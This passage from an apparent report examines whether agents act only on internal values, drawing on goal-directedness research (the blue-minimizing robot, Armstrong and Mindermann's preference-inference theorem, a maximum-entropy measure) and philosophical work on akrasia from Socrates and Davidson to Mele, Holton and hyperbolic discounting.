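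*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but proposes a different fix. A program that uses a utility function to predict the twitching robot has to encode the robot's behaviour in that function and also include a way to maximise it. This makes it longer than a program that simply generates the twitches, and its predictions are no better. For a chess engine, however, "it is trying to win" is a short description that rules out many moves.

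Without some such repair, as-if values make the exclusive reading true of every system there is, including the twitching robot and the leaf.

### Executing a behaviour or pursuing a goal

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot rolls forward, sweeping the camera around. If the blue component of the image passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue part, and carries on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

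If a grey projector casts a blue hologram in a room, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram every time it enters, to no effect. If a lens over its camera inverts the colours, so that yellow things look blue, the robot starts shooting yellow things without resisting the lens or correcting for it. Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders may have wanted to destroy something blue, but they gave the robot only a rule about pixels. One could still devise a goal that fits its behaviour, such as minimising whatever looks blue through the current lens except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, and *U* is the extreme case.

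By contrast, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view. He called treating a system this way the *intentional stance*. The goal need not be written down anywhere inside the system. In a town with blue cars and no holograms, "it wants to get rid of blue things" predicts the robot's behaviour very well, so a follower of Dennett could credit the robot with that goal. In the room with the projector, that description fails to predict what the robot does, and a description of its program does better.

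Alexander and Dennett therefore needn't disagree about the hologram room. They disagree about the town, where the same robot runs the same program. For the claim about AI, Alexander's distinction seems more useful, because people use the claim to predict what a system will do in circumstances it has never encountered. A follower of Dennett could make his view nearly as useful by requiring a goal to predict behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but the values would still be as-if values, only better tested.

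Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, complicated the case with a second robot that behaves just like the first but works differently. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot does have an internal ranking and acts on it. It still fails in the hologram room because its model of the world is wrong and can't improve. So the same futile laser fire can come from an agent with no goal or from one with a goal and a mistaken model of colour.

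Alexander then imagines that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's program and learns about itself only by watching the robot's behaviour. It might conclude that its goal is to destroy blue. If someone teaches it how a hologram works, it will understand, but the laser will keep firing at the hologram. After somebody fits the lens, the module may be ashamed of shooting yellow things and wonder why it can't find the willpower to stop.

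If the whole robot is one generally intelligent agent, it is a counterexample to the exclusive reading. A defender of that reading will answer that only the module is the agent, and that firing the laser is no more the module's action than a sneeze is a person's. That answer seems right for a module with no influence over anything. It is harder to apply to the student, because her deliberation did get her into bed on time before her hand picked up the phone.

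### One slice of cake

Computer scientists face a practical version of this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a technique for machines to learn what people want by watching them. It starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, the rule that scores what happens, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse version usually assumes that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random noise. But human mistakes are often systematic, and a method that assumes mistakes are random will eventually infer that a person wanted a mistake they keep repeating.

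Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming that people are rational. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which contains all of the person's competence and biases and turns *R* into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out *p* and *R*.

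A woman on a diet can have cake or an apple at an office party, and she eats the cake. At least four descriptions fit what she does.

| Who she might be | How she scores the options | How she turns scores into action |
|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | Cake 1, apple 0 | She takes the option with the highest score |
| A health-lover with a planning bias | Cake 0, apple 1 | She takes the highest, except that she takes anything sweet within reach |
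| A cake-hater | Cake −1, apple 0 | She takes the option with the lowest score |
| Someone with no values in the matter | Cake 0, apple 0 | She eats cake whatever the scores are |

The cake-hater behaves just like the cake-lover because her scores and her planner both have the opposite sign, and the two minus signs cancel. Watching her at more parties won't show which description is right, because one can extend each row to cover everything she would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy, as in the bottom row.

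The bottom row is the blue-minimizing robot again, and it is important for the exclusive reading. A woman who eats cake whatever the scores are is a counterexample to that reading, while a rational cake-lover is not. Since the two behave identically in every possible situation, behaviour alone cannot settle whether the exclusive reading is true of a given woman.

It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They show that an observer can build the cake-lover, the cake-hater and the woman without values out of the policy alone with very little extra code, so that in any reasonable programming language all three come close to being the simplest explanations possible. They also show that flipping both signs in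 any explanation yields another of about the same length. The health-lover with a bias therefore has a double who scores health as bad and whose planner aims, with the bias suitably reversed, at the lowest score. Simplicity can't tell the two apart. (The word "reasonable" is needed because one could invent a language in which a favoured explanation was a single character.)

They also argue that the explanation most people would accept, probably the health-lover with a bias, is much longer than the odd ones. It would have to state how strong each bias is and when it applies, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and there is a decent objection to it. The same reasoning would seem to show that we can't use simplicity to find the laws of physics, since we can always describe the universe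 as an empty beginning plus a law listing everything that happens. If simplicity still works in physics, the sensible account of a person might also be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, however complicated it looks. But the objection doesn't affect the result about minus signs, which holds whichever explanation is shortest.

People do judge each other's motives, and often agree. Most of the dieter's colleagues would say that she wants to be healthy and gave in. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. A related essay, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, contrasts the preference stance, which people take to find out what others want so as to satisfy it, with Dennett's intentional stance, which they take to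 predict what others will do. All four rows of the table are equally good for predicting what the dieter will eat, but they have very different implications for what to buy her for her birthday.

### Looking inside

The theorem is about what one can infer from behaviour, so examining the agent's internals might still settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot.

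Suppose Alice runs on a program that anyone can read. The mercenary version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The romantic version estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two versions act alike in this hand, but a reader of the code could tell which Alice was playing, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a brain or a trained neural network don't come with names.

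Looking inside an agent can help only if we know what to look for. On the simplest account, a value is internal when something in the agent represents one outcome as better than another. An action with no such representation behind it would then be a counterexample to the exclusive reading. Wei Dai's robot would provide no counterexamples, while Alexander's would provide many, though it is not generally intelligent.

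It is hard to say what counts as a representation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written on goals and agency, asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive built from separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts the company's earnings under each plan, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of making money within the law, but the combined system does, so the value can't be found in any single component. Representing a value is also not enough to make it internal. A biographer of Napoleon can have a detailed model of his priorities without acting on them.

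The biographer's model lacks a role in *selecting her actions*. This role is central to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. An agentic planner uses a model of how its actions cause outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria. A system that continues the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" with an excellent plan qualifies only if it chose those words to promote some objective. MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, does qualify. In a concession to Dennett, Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning that one can predict it on that basis. The system doesn't need an explicit objective function or constant goals.

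By this test, a counterexample is an action that the agent would have performed however it ranked the outcomes. One example is the woman eating cake whatever the scores are. Another is a person pulling a hand off a hot stove, if that counts as an action. In principle, one can check by changing only the ranking and seeing whether the action changes. But Carlsmith warns that the line between reflex and planning can blur quickly. All complex thought consists of simpler steps, many of them as mechanical as that reflex, so finding such steps behind an action doesn't show that the agent wasn't planning.

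Ngo also distinguishes the objective of a designer or selection process from the agent's own goal. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complicated societies, but an insect need not have any concept of a society. Ngo thinks of goals as built from whatever concepts the agent has, and of agency as a matter of degree, involving several abilities, including planning, weighing consequences and keeping the same goals over time. A calculator probably has none of these abilities, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has one of them to a small degree. If agency is a matter of degree, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether some systems act on their own values, which is a difficulty for the claim that a general-purpose AI must act only on an internal value system.

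Another test is whether the agent's behaviour changes suitably when the means or the outcome changes. The hologram room tests this, because shooting no longer works and the robot shoots anyway. Psychologists run a similar test on rats by spoiling a food the rats have learned to work for. An action counts against the exclusive reading if it persists after the agent knows that it no longer achieves anything the agent wants. If the agent does not know this, the persistence may be an error, as with Wei Dai's robot and its faulty grid.

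"Suitably" also needs care. Ngo points out that someone who wants a coffee may well not order ten to make sure that at least one arrives. He thinks this need not show that other values are holding the person back, since the goal may simply have been to get a coffee in the usual way. He also says he would shrug and drop the goal of putting a cup on a table if it turned out to require world peace. Armstrong and Mindermann's doubles respond to every change exactly as the originals do, so the test favours the health-lover over her double only if we make the very modest normative assumption that people generally take means to what they rate highly.

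MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's criterion into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting a system. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The other guesses at random. The score is the difference between the average logarithms of the probabilities that the two assign to what the system does. Their mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

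0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The measure avoids the triviality of *U* by letting researchers define the goal over variables such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese, leaving out the system's own actions. If they include the actions, every policy without randomness gets the top score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. In a small simulated world with a cliff, they also found that the score fell as they enlarged the target area, even for agents that played perfectly, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Picking up a phone that is lying on the pillow would presumably be weak evidence of a goal for the same reason.

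A low score is therefore not a counterexample to the exclusive reading, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. A high score doesn't identify the value either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the measure tracks how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the fleeing mouse a negative score. And if a mouse can fill its stomach only by getting cheese, it will score at least as high for cheese as for a full stomach, whichever of them it wants for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues accept that methods for examining a network's internal workings could do better here, and they hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states as well as its behaviour.

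An action comes from an internal value if the agent represents some outcome as better, that representation helps to select the action, and the action would change suitably if the outcome or the means changed. No single test is enough, but together they make the exclusive reading falsifiable. The student who unlocked her phone before thinking about it may well fail them. If she would reach for it just as quickly on a night when she knew there was nothing new to watch, it is hard to see which outcome she was ranking highly.

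The student who thinks "I should stop now" and opens another video, however, may pass all three tests. She would put the phone down if the videos ran out, and she would look for the charger if the battery died. She may rank the next video highly while still judging that it would be better to sleep.

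## Acting against one's better judgement

If the student can rank the next video highly while still judging that sleep would be better, then what moves her can differ from what she thinks best. Some philosophers since Socrates have denied that anyone can freely act against their better judgement, which is called akrasia. If they are right, akrasia never happens and can't be a counterexample to any of the three readings.

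Most recent discussion starts from Davidson's 1970 definition, on which an akratic agent intentionally does one thing while believing she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Whether an action is intentional depends on how the agent thinks of it. Davidson imagines a man who thinks it best not to send a valentine to Marjorie Morningstar, and who sends one to Marjorie Eveningstar without knowing they are the same woman. The man isn't akratic, because he never meant to send Morningstar anything.

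Akrasia need not involve morality or pleasure. Julia Haas discusses an example in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* in which Davidson, lying in bed, realises he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He thinks it would be better to stay there and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

### Denying that it happens

In Plato's *Protagoras* (here in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1924), Socrates describes a popular view of knowledge as a sort of slave, which passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. On this view, a man often knows what is best but does something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates argues that people who say this contradict their own assumptions:

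1. When pressed, they call a pleasure bad only because it later brings pain or costs them greater pleasures. So they have no measure of good apart from pleasure.
2. "The good" can therefore replace "pleasure" in their explanation. The man now does what he knows to be bad because he is overcome by the good, which is ridiculous.
3. All they can mean is that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
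4. Nobody would knowingly accept that exchange, so he must have misjudged the amounts.

Socrates thinks people easily misjudge pleasures because nearby ones look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. Suppose another hour of videos is worth 3 to the student and a clear head in the exam is worth 10. At midnight, with the exam nine hours away, the clear head seems worth only 2. She picks the videos by mistake, which a better "art of measurement" would have prevented.

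If so, she is no different from the student who misreads the clock, and all three readings remain tenable. The endorsed reading is especially plausible, because in that case people value a single thing, measured on a single scale.

Step 2 fails if people value anything besides pleasure. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake can tell a pleasant lie that she thinks wrong, and it would be inaccurate to say that the good overcame her. The argument has trouble even if pleasure is the only value. Socrates expects correct measurement to remove the power of the nearby pleasure, but some appearances persist after we correct for them. A straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who has just run a finger along it. Similarly, the student may know that a clear head is worth 10 and still keep scrolling.

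In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion as Socrates without assuming anything about pleasure. He argued from what it is to make a judgement such as "I ought to sleep". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The function of such a judgement is to guide conduct.
2. To guide conduct, it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
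3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me sleep", answers that question.
4. Anyone who accepts a judgement must accept what it entails, so a student who accepts "I ought to sleep" also accepts the command.
5. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.

On Hare's view, a student who is still scrolling at midnight either can't stop or doesn't really think she ought to. His example of someone who can't stop is Medea, whom he took to be helpless against her emotions. In other cases, he thought, people use "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report what most people would say they ought to do.

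No doubt some people who act against their stated judgement can't stop themselves, and others are only reporting what other people think is best. But Austin, calmly helping himself to a second portion of ice cream, doesn't seem unable to stop, and Sam isn't reporting other people's opinions about wine. Hare would ask what the alternative is. We find it odd if a person thinks one action the best and does another, but not if she thinks one stone the roundest and picks up another. That difference is hard to explain if judgements about what is best have no special connection with action.

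But Hare's view isn't the only way to explain the oddness. Step 2 treats guidance as all or nothing. A judgement could guide conduct by usually moving the person who makes it, as a recipe guides a cook who sometimes ignores it. We would still be surprised when the judgement didn't move them.

Hare accepted that, on his view, people by definition do what they think they ought to do, if they can. So whatever the student freely does at midnight, it follows that she didn't sincerely think she ought to do something else. This protects the endorsed reading, but only by definition, just as *U*, the utility function built from her own policy, makes her a perfect maximiser whatever she does.

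### Aristotle's weak and impetuous people

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes two ways of lacking self-control. Weak people deliberate and reach a conclusion, but their emotions stop them from standing by it. Impetuous people follow their emotions without deliberating. Keen and excitable people are especially prone to this, because they "do not wait for the argument". Aristotle says that people who see an emotion coming can rouse their reason in time to resist it, just as people who tickle someone else first don't feel ticklish when their own turn comes.

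Impetuosity is what this report calls impulsive action. The student who unlocks her phone before thinking is impetuous, while the one who thinks "I should stop now" and opens another video is weak. Only the weak student clearly fits Davidson's definition. The impetuous student may not be judging anything when she unlocks her phone, or she may hold a view about phones in bed that hasn't come to mind.

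The weak student compares two courses of action and takes the one she thinks worse, which is a problem for the endorsed reading. The impetuous student may not have compared anything, so she is a bigger problem for the exclusive reading than the weak student is.

In a later chapter, *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue*, Aristotle contrasts people who lack self-control with profligates. A profligate pursues excess deliberately, sticks to that purpose and feels no remorse. Someone who lacks self-control knows what he is doing and tends to regret it. Aristotle likens profligacy to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and lack of self-control to epilepsy, which is intermittent. The endorsed reading describes the profligate well, as it does the paperclip maximizer, which also pursues its purpose without remorse, but it doesn't describe a man who regrets his motive every time he acts on it.

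### Davidson's three principles

Davidson said that nobody could prove that akratic actions exist, but that he was absolutely certain they do. He was also drawn to two principles that seem to rule them out. With akrasia itself as the third, they are:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
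- **P2.** If someone judges *a* to be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** Some actions are akratic.

Let *a* be sleeping and *b* be scrolling. The student judges it better to sleep, so by P2 she wants to sleep more than she wants to scroll. She believes she is free to do either. By P1, if she does either intentionally, she will sleep. But she is scrolling intentionally, so it seems that one of the three principles must be false.

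Davidson kept all three. His solution depends on the phrase "all things considered", which appears in his definition of akrasia but not in P2. When people deliberate, he suggested, they begin with judgements of this form:

In light of *r*, *a* is prima facie better than *b*.

The student can judge that sleeping is better in light of the exam and that scrolling is better in light of how funny the videos are. These judgements don't contradict each other, because each is only about which option a particular consideration favours. She can then judge that sleeping is better in light of the exam, the videos and everything else she thinks relevant. This is her all-things-considered judgement. Like the first two, it is about what certain considerations favour, and it is not yet the judgement that sleeping is simply better.

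The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the student to Hercule Poirot, who may think that his evidence so far points on balance to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. The akratic student likewise thinks that her reasons on balance favour sleeping, but she doesn't make the unconditional judgement that "sleeping is better than scrolling". P2 applies only to someone who has made that judgement, so she can scroll intentionally without violating P1 or P2. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Davidson's later work implies that she even makes an unconditional judgement in favour of scrolling, because he came to identify intentions with such judgements.

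Davidson considers her irrational even though she hasn't contradicted herself. She has violated what he calls the principle of continence, which is that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available. She has a reason to scroll, since the videos are funny, but she has no reason to scroll rather than sleep, given everything she takes to count in favour of sleep. Davidson says such a person finds something "surd" in her own behaviour, meaning something she can't make sense of.

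This account strongly supports the exclusive reading. If every intentional action goes with an unconditional judgement that it is the better action, then every intentional action comes from a ranking. The endorsed reading can hold only if that final judgement counts as endorsement. It would be a strange sort of endorsement, since the student can't make sense of the judgement on reflection and thinks her reasons, taken together, favour the opposite action.

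### Sam's unconditional judgement

Bratman introduced Sam, the man with the bottle of wine, as an objection to Davidson. Sam tells his friend that abstaining would be best, not merely that his reasons favour it. If he means it, he has drawn the conclusion that Davidson's akratic never draws, and P1 and P2 imply that he can't be drinking intentionally while believing he is free to stop.

Nothing in the story suggests that Sam only thinks he has taken that step. Unlike Poirot, who holds back because he may need more evidence, Sam isn't waiting to learn anything more about wine or tomorrow morning. Insisting that he can't have reached the conclusion because he didn't act on it would repeat Hare's argument. Sergio Tenenbaum, in a chapter for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, reports that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that weak-willed agents judge their action to be unconditionally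 better. He adds that some, including Bratman and David Pears, think people can act against an unconditional judgement.

Sam doesn't endorse his drinking in any sense, so the endorsed reading is false if someone like him is possible. But he does want wine, and his desire presumably tracks what wine does for him. He would go to the cupboard if the bottle ran out, and he would stop if he found that the bottle held grape juice. Something in Sam therefore meets the tests for an internal value, because it ranks drinking above not drinking and selects his action accordingly. Akrasia of this kind is compatible with the exclusive reading, and with the weak reading too, because the akratic person still acts on a desire.

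### When wanting and valuing come apart

If Sam's case is possible, P1 or P2 must be false. Alfred Mele rejects P2. He holds that how strongly an agent desires something may not match how good she judges it to be. One of his explanations is that a reward that seems close can motivate people out of proportion to how much they value it.

Socrates also appealed to closeness, but in his account it distorts the student's estimate of value. At midnight a clear head looks worth only 2 to her, when it is really worth 10. In Mele's account, she can correctly value the clear head at 10 and the videos at 3 and still keep scrolling, because her desire for the videos is stronger.

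Michael Stocker argued that the connection between what people value and what moves them is weaker still. Because mood, energy and interest all come between the two, he thought it a mistake to expect them to match. Sam, who is depressed, fits this description better than that of a man carried away by a nearby pleasure.

Mele's account rules out the endorsed reading. Whether the exclusive reading holds depends on what the value system includes. If it includes only the student's evaluations, her action didn't come from it alone, since those evaluations strongly favoured sleep. If it also includes the ranking given by her desires, she did act on it, but it contains two rankings that disagree. Including her desires is reasonable here, because they respond to what the alternatives offer rather than merely pushing her to act. But a defender of the exclusive reading who includes them can no longer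 predict what an agent will do from what the agent sincerely says is best.

Buss and Tenenbaum object that accounts like Mele's make akrasia look too much like compulsion. If someone is horrified at the thought of doing something and then finds herself doing it because the desire is so strong, it is hard to see in what sense she acted freely.

### Whether weakness differs from compulsion

Gary Watson had already raised this worry in *Skepticism About Weakness of Will* (1977). Suppose two people both judge that they shouldn't have another drink, but both have one anyway. We call one weak and the other compelled, because the weak one could have resisted. Watson asks why she didn't resist if she could have.

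She might have decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, but then she has changed her mind about what is best. She might have underestimated the effort, but then her fault is misjudgement. If we rule out both explanations, the obvious one left is that she was unable to resist, like the compulsive drinker. Watson proposed a different contrast between them, in which weak people give in to desires they could have resisted if they had normal self-control, while compulsive people have desires that even normal self-control would not overcome.

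This is a serious argument, but it assumes that an unused ability always needs one of these explanations. People often fail to use abilities they have. Someone who knows a colleague's name can go blank while introducing him, and it would be odd to conclude that she was unable to remember it in the way a stranger would be. Perhaps the weak drinker had the ability to resist but didn't use it, and no further explanation can be given in terms of reasons.

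In his contribution to the Brains Blog discussion, the philosopher Neil Levy describes a case that seems to favour this reply. Nessa thinks she judges that she ought to spend the evening on a paper she has promised, but she watches Netflix instead. She would have worked if someone had paid her to, or if there had been less to watch, and she has sometimes resisted in very similar situations. That makes her quite unlike a person with an irresistible urge. But the case doesn't settle the matter, because payment would have given her a new motive, and Watson could say that she was unable to resist without one.

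If Watson is right that nobody *freely* acts against her better judgement, the endorsed reading can still hold for free action. But restricting the claim to free action removes much of its content. A compulsive drinker may plan a trip to the shop, remember when it closes and hide the bottle from her family, and an observer who knew only what she endorsed would predict none of this.

Tamar Schapiro has recently raised a similar possibility. She thinks a weak-willed person gives up her role as deliberator and lets an instinctive part of herself, her "inner animal", take over. Her will isn't engaged at all, and arguably she doesn't act. On this view, one could defend the endorsed reading by setting weak-willed behaviour aside. But Schapiro also thinks the person is in bad faith, because nobody can really become only her inner animal. She therefore remains responsible for having given up the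 decision.

### Changing one's mind at the last moment

Levy thinks that many people like Nessa don't act against their judgement. In the version he develops at most length, she judged earlier that she ought to work, but has changed her mind by the time she turns on the television. Levy calls this *judgement shift*, a term he takes from Richard Holton. Roughly, he suggests that an unexpected sign of a reward conflicts with what the brain was predicting, and that changing the judgement is one way to remove the conflict. Nessa then finds an exception that covers tonight, perhaps that the day has been especially trying.

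He calls the extension from addiction to ordinary temptation doubly speculative. He used to think that people give in because they have used up their self-control, but he lost confidence in this when crucial experiments failed to replicate. He also does not expect judgement shift to explain every case. He suspects that some people never held the judgement they reported, because they mistook what would be prudent or moral for what they thought best overall. Others may have desires that do not match their judgements, as Mele says.

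If judgement shift is right, people interrupted while giving in will defend what they are doing. Many surely would, but Sam doesn't, and neither would the student, who at midnight would have agreed with her friend that it was better to stop. Levy can answer that people have patchy access to their own judgements, so what they say when questioned may not be what they think. That is true, but it also weakens his evidence, since we know about Nessa's original judgement from what she says.

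Nora Heinzelmann, another contributor to the Brains Blog discussion, explains that economists' models of impatience can describe a diner who resolves to skip dessert and then comes to prefer it as it gets closer, but not one who orders dessert while sincerely judging that she would do better to skip it.

If every apparent case of akrasia is a judgement shift, the endorsed reading holds at each moment but not over a whole evening. Nessa favours work at seven and television at eight, and by breakfast she may favour work again. She endorses each action as she performs it, but no single set of values she endorses produces them all. The exclusive reading isn't affected, since she always acts on her current ranking.

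Alison McIntyre argues that someone who acts akratically, giving in while remaining clear about her reasons, is usually less irrational than someone who talks herself into thinking that her reasons have changed. She holds this even though such a judgement shift brings judgement and action into agreement.

### Breaking a resolution

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton treats weakness of will as a failure to persist in one's resolutions. A *resolution*, in his sense, is an intention formed to withstand expected temptations. A woman might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, knowing that she will feel lazy by then. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg. Revising a resolution is weak-willed only if the revision is unreasonable, and Holton doesn't think one can specify in purely descriptive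 terms which revisions are unreasonable.

Aristotle considers a similar question in *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*. He asks whether a person lacks self-control if he abandons any purpose at all, or only if he abandons a right one. He answers that, strictly speaking, only abandoning a right purpose shows a lack of self-control.

Weakness of will in Holton's sense doesn't require people to act against their judgement at the time. The runner may have decided by Tuesday evening that running isn't best after all. Such cases show that people fail to keep to their plans, but they don't refute the endorsed reading as a claim about any given moment. Holton accepts that akrasia occurs and thinks philosophers were wrong to call it "weakness of will", so his account doesn't make Sam's case any weaker as an objection to that reading.

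Whether they gave it the wrong name is a question about ordinary language, and Mele tested it by surveying university students. In the main story, Joe judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to smoke his last cigarette that night. He never decides to quit, and he smokes as usual the next morning, so he goes against his judgement without breaking a resolution.

| Mele's question | Responses |
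|---|---|
| What does "weakness of will" mean? | About 15% mentioned doing what one knew or believed one should not do; one student mentioned doing what one had decided or resolved not to do |
| Which description fits it better? | Acting against a belief or knowledge 49%, acting against a decision or intention 33%, neither 18% |
| "Joe displays some weakness of will" | 80% agreed, 16% disagreed |
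| "Joe does not display any weakness of will" | 38% agreed, 58% disagreed |
| Does Joe display any weakness of will? | 73% said yes |

May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, were not persuaded by Mele's evidence. They noted that Joe talks of having to psych himself up to make the decision, so some readers may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then broken that resolution. Agreeing that he shows "some" weakness also commits people to very little. And the share of people who denied that Joe was weak rose from 16% to 38% when Mele put the statement in the negative, which suggests that the wording strongly affected their answers.

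Their own first experiment gave 97 people in Santa Barbara one of four stories each, which varied whether the main character went against a judgement, a resolution, both or neither. Newman, whose doctor has warned him about his weight, goes against both when he eats from a box of donuts that a colleague brings in two weeks into his diet. Christabel, a married Victorian lady, thinks an affair isn't her best option but plans one anyway and goes through with it, so she violates only her judgement. People were more willing to call a character weak-willed if the character violated either a judgement or a resolution, and violating both had the strongest effect. The stories differed in other ways too, so May and Holton ran a second experiment in which every version was about the same skydiving jump, and got roughly similar results. They concluded that neither Mele nor Holton had been quite right,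 and that weakness of will is more like a cluster of typical features, including the moral quality of the action, than something with a strict definition.

The surveys can't show that akrasia happens, since they are about how people use a phrase. They do bear a little on Hare, who thought that the impossibility of akrasia followed from the meaning of evaluative words. If it did, one might expect ordinary speakers to find something contradictory in Joe's story, and most of Mele's students seem to have had no trouble making sense of it. (He didn't ask them directly whether it made sense.)

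Once we separate akrasia from breaking resolutions, people can be akratic with great determination. Yao, in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, discusses this possibility, and Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that it is common. Koi's examples include Jenny, a professional athlete who has concluded that it would be best to retire because of her injuries. She can afford to, and she has come to resent the sport. Yet she still trains through the pain and keeps to a strict diet and sleep schedule. Going against her better judgement every day takes all her self-control.

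Jenny's case is at least as much of a problem for the endorsed reading as Sam's. Her training is organised, long-lasting and skilful, so it is harder to dismiss than Sam's drinking as a lapse in a system that otherwise works. She does not think her career is worth the pain, although an observer would naturally infer from her training that she does.

Koi also points out that people sometimes form an intention before they have ranked their options, or when the options seem equal or impossible to compare. Suppose somebody accepts one of two very different jobs without ranking it above the other, and then needs self-control to avoid backing out when the other employer calls again. Her intention, rather than a ranking, seems to keep her to her choice. This case challenges the exclusive reading more directly than Sam's wine does. Defenders of that reading can reply that she ranks having either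 job above having neither, and keeping to a decision above endlessly reopening it, but these rankings would have supported her equally well if she had taken the other job.

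## How impulses arise in humans and animals

Philosophers mostly take a want like Sam's desire for wine as given. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to find out where such wants come from, often by experimenting on rats and pigeons. The processes they have found have little in common. In some, the animal still acts on a ranking of outcomes, though the ranking may be unstable or outdated. In others, it is hard to find any ranking that favours what the animal does.

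### Preferences that reverse with time

Mele's point about the pull of nearby rewards has a mathematical counterpart. *Hyperbolic discounting* is a formula for how the value of a reward might depend on its distance in time. A reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has the present value

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1 per day, and that someone has to choose between 50 units of something and 100 units three days later.

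| When the 50 arrives | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | The 50 |
| In two days | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | Neither |
| In ten days | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | The 100 |

Ten days beforehand, she plans to wait for the 100. When the day comes, she takes the 50, although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

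Someone who discounts *exponentially* doesn't change her mind like this. For her, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ, so *V* = *A*δᴰ. If the 50 is *d* days away, the ratio of its value to that of the 100 is

50δᵈ / 100δᵈ⁺³ = 1 / (2δ³).

Because *d* cancels out, waiting can't change which reward she prefers. With δ at 0.7 she is very impatient and takes the 50 today (50 against 34), and she would also have chosen it ten days ahead (1.4 against 1.0). With δ at 0.9 she prefers the 100 on both days. Her preference could still reverse if she discounted two kinds of reward at different rates, as people might with food and gold.

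The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of temptation on hyperbolic discounting. As Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) describe it in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, short-term considerations overwhelm the long view, and the will protects long-term preferences from them. Heinzelmann's diner, in the Brains Blog discussion, fits the theory well. When she orders, the dessert is minutes away and the good night's sleep she will lose by eating it is still hours away, so she abandons her plan to skip dessert. Heinzelmann considers the theory powerful because it can predict when a preference will reverse. She also cites a comparison in which heroin addicts discounted delayed rewards more steeply than people who didn't use drugs. In the same discussion, the psychologist Agnes Moors says that smokers discount more steeply too, but it is unclear whether this leads people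 to smoke or results from smoking.

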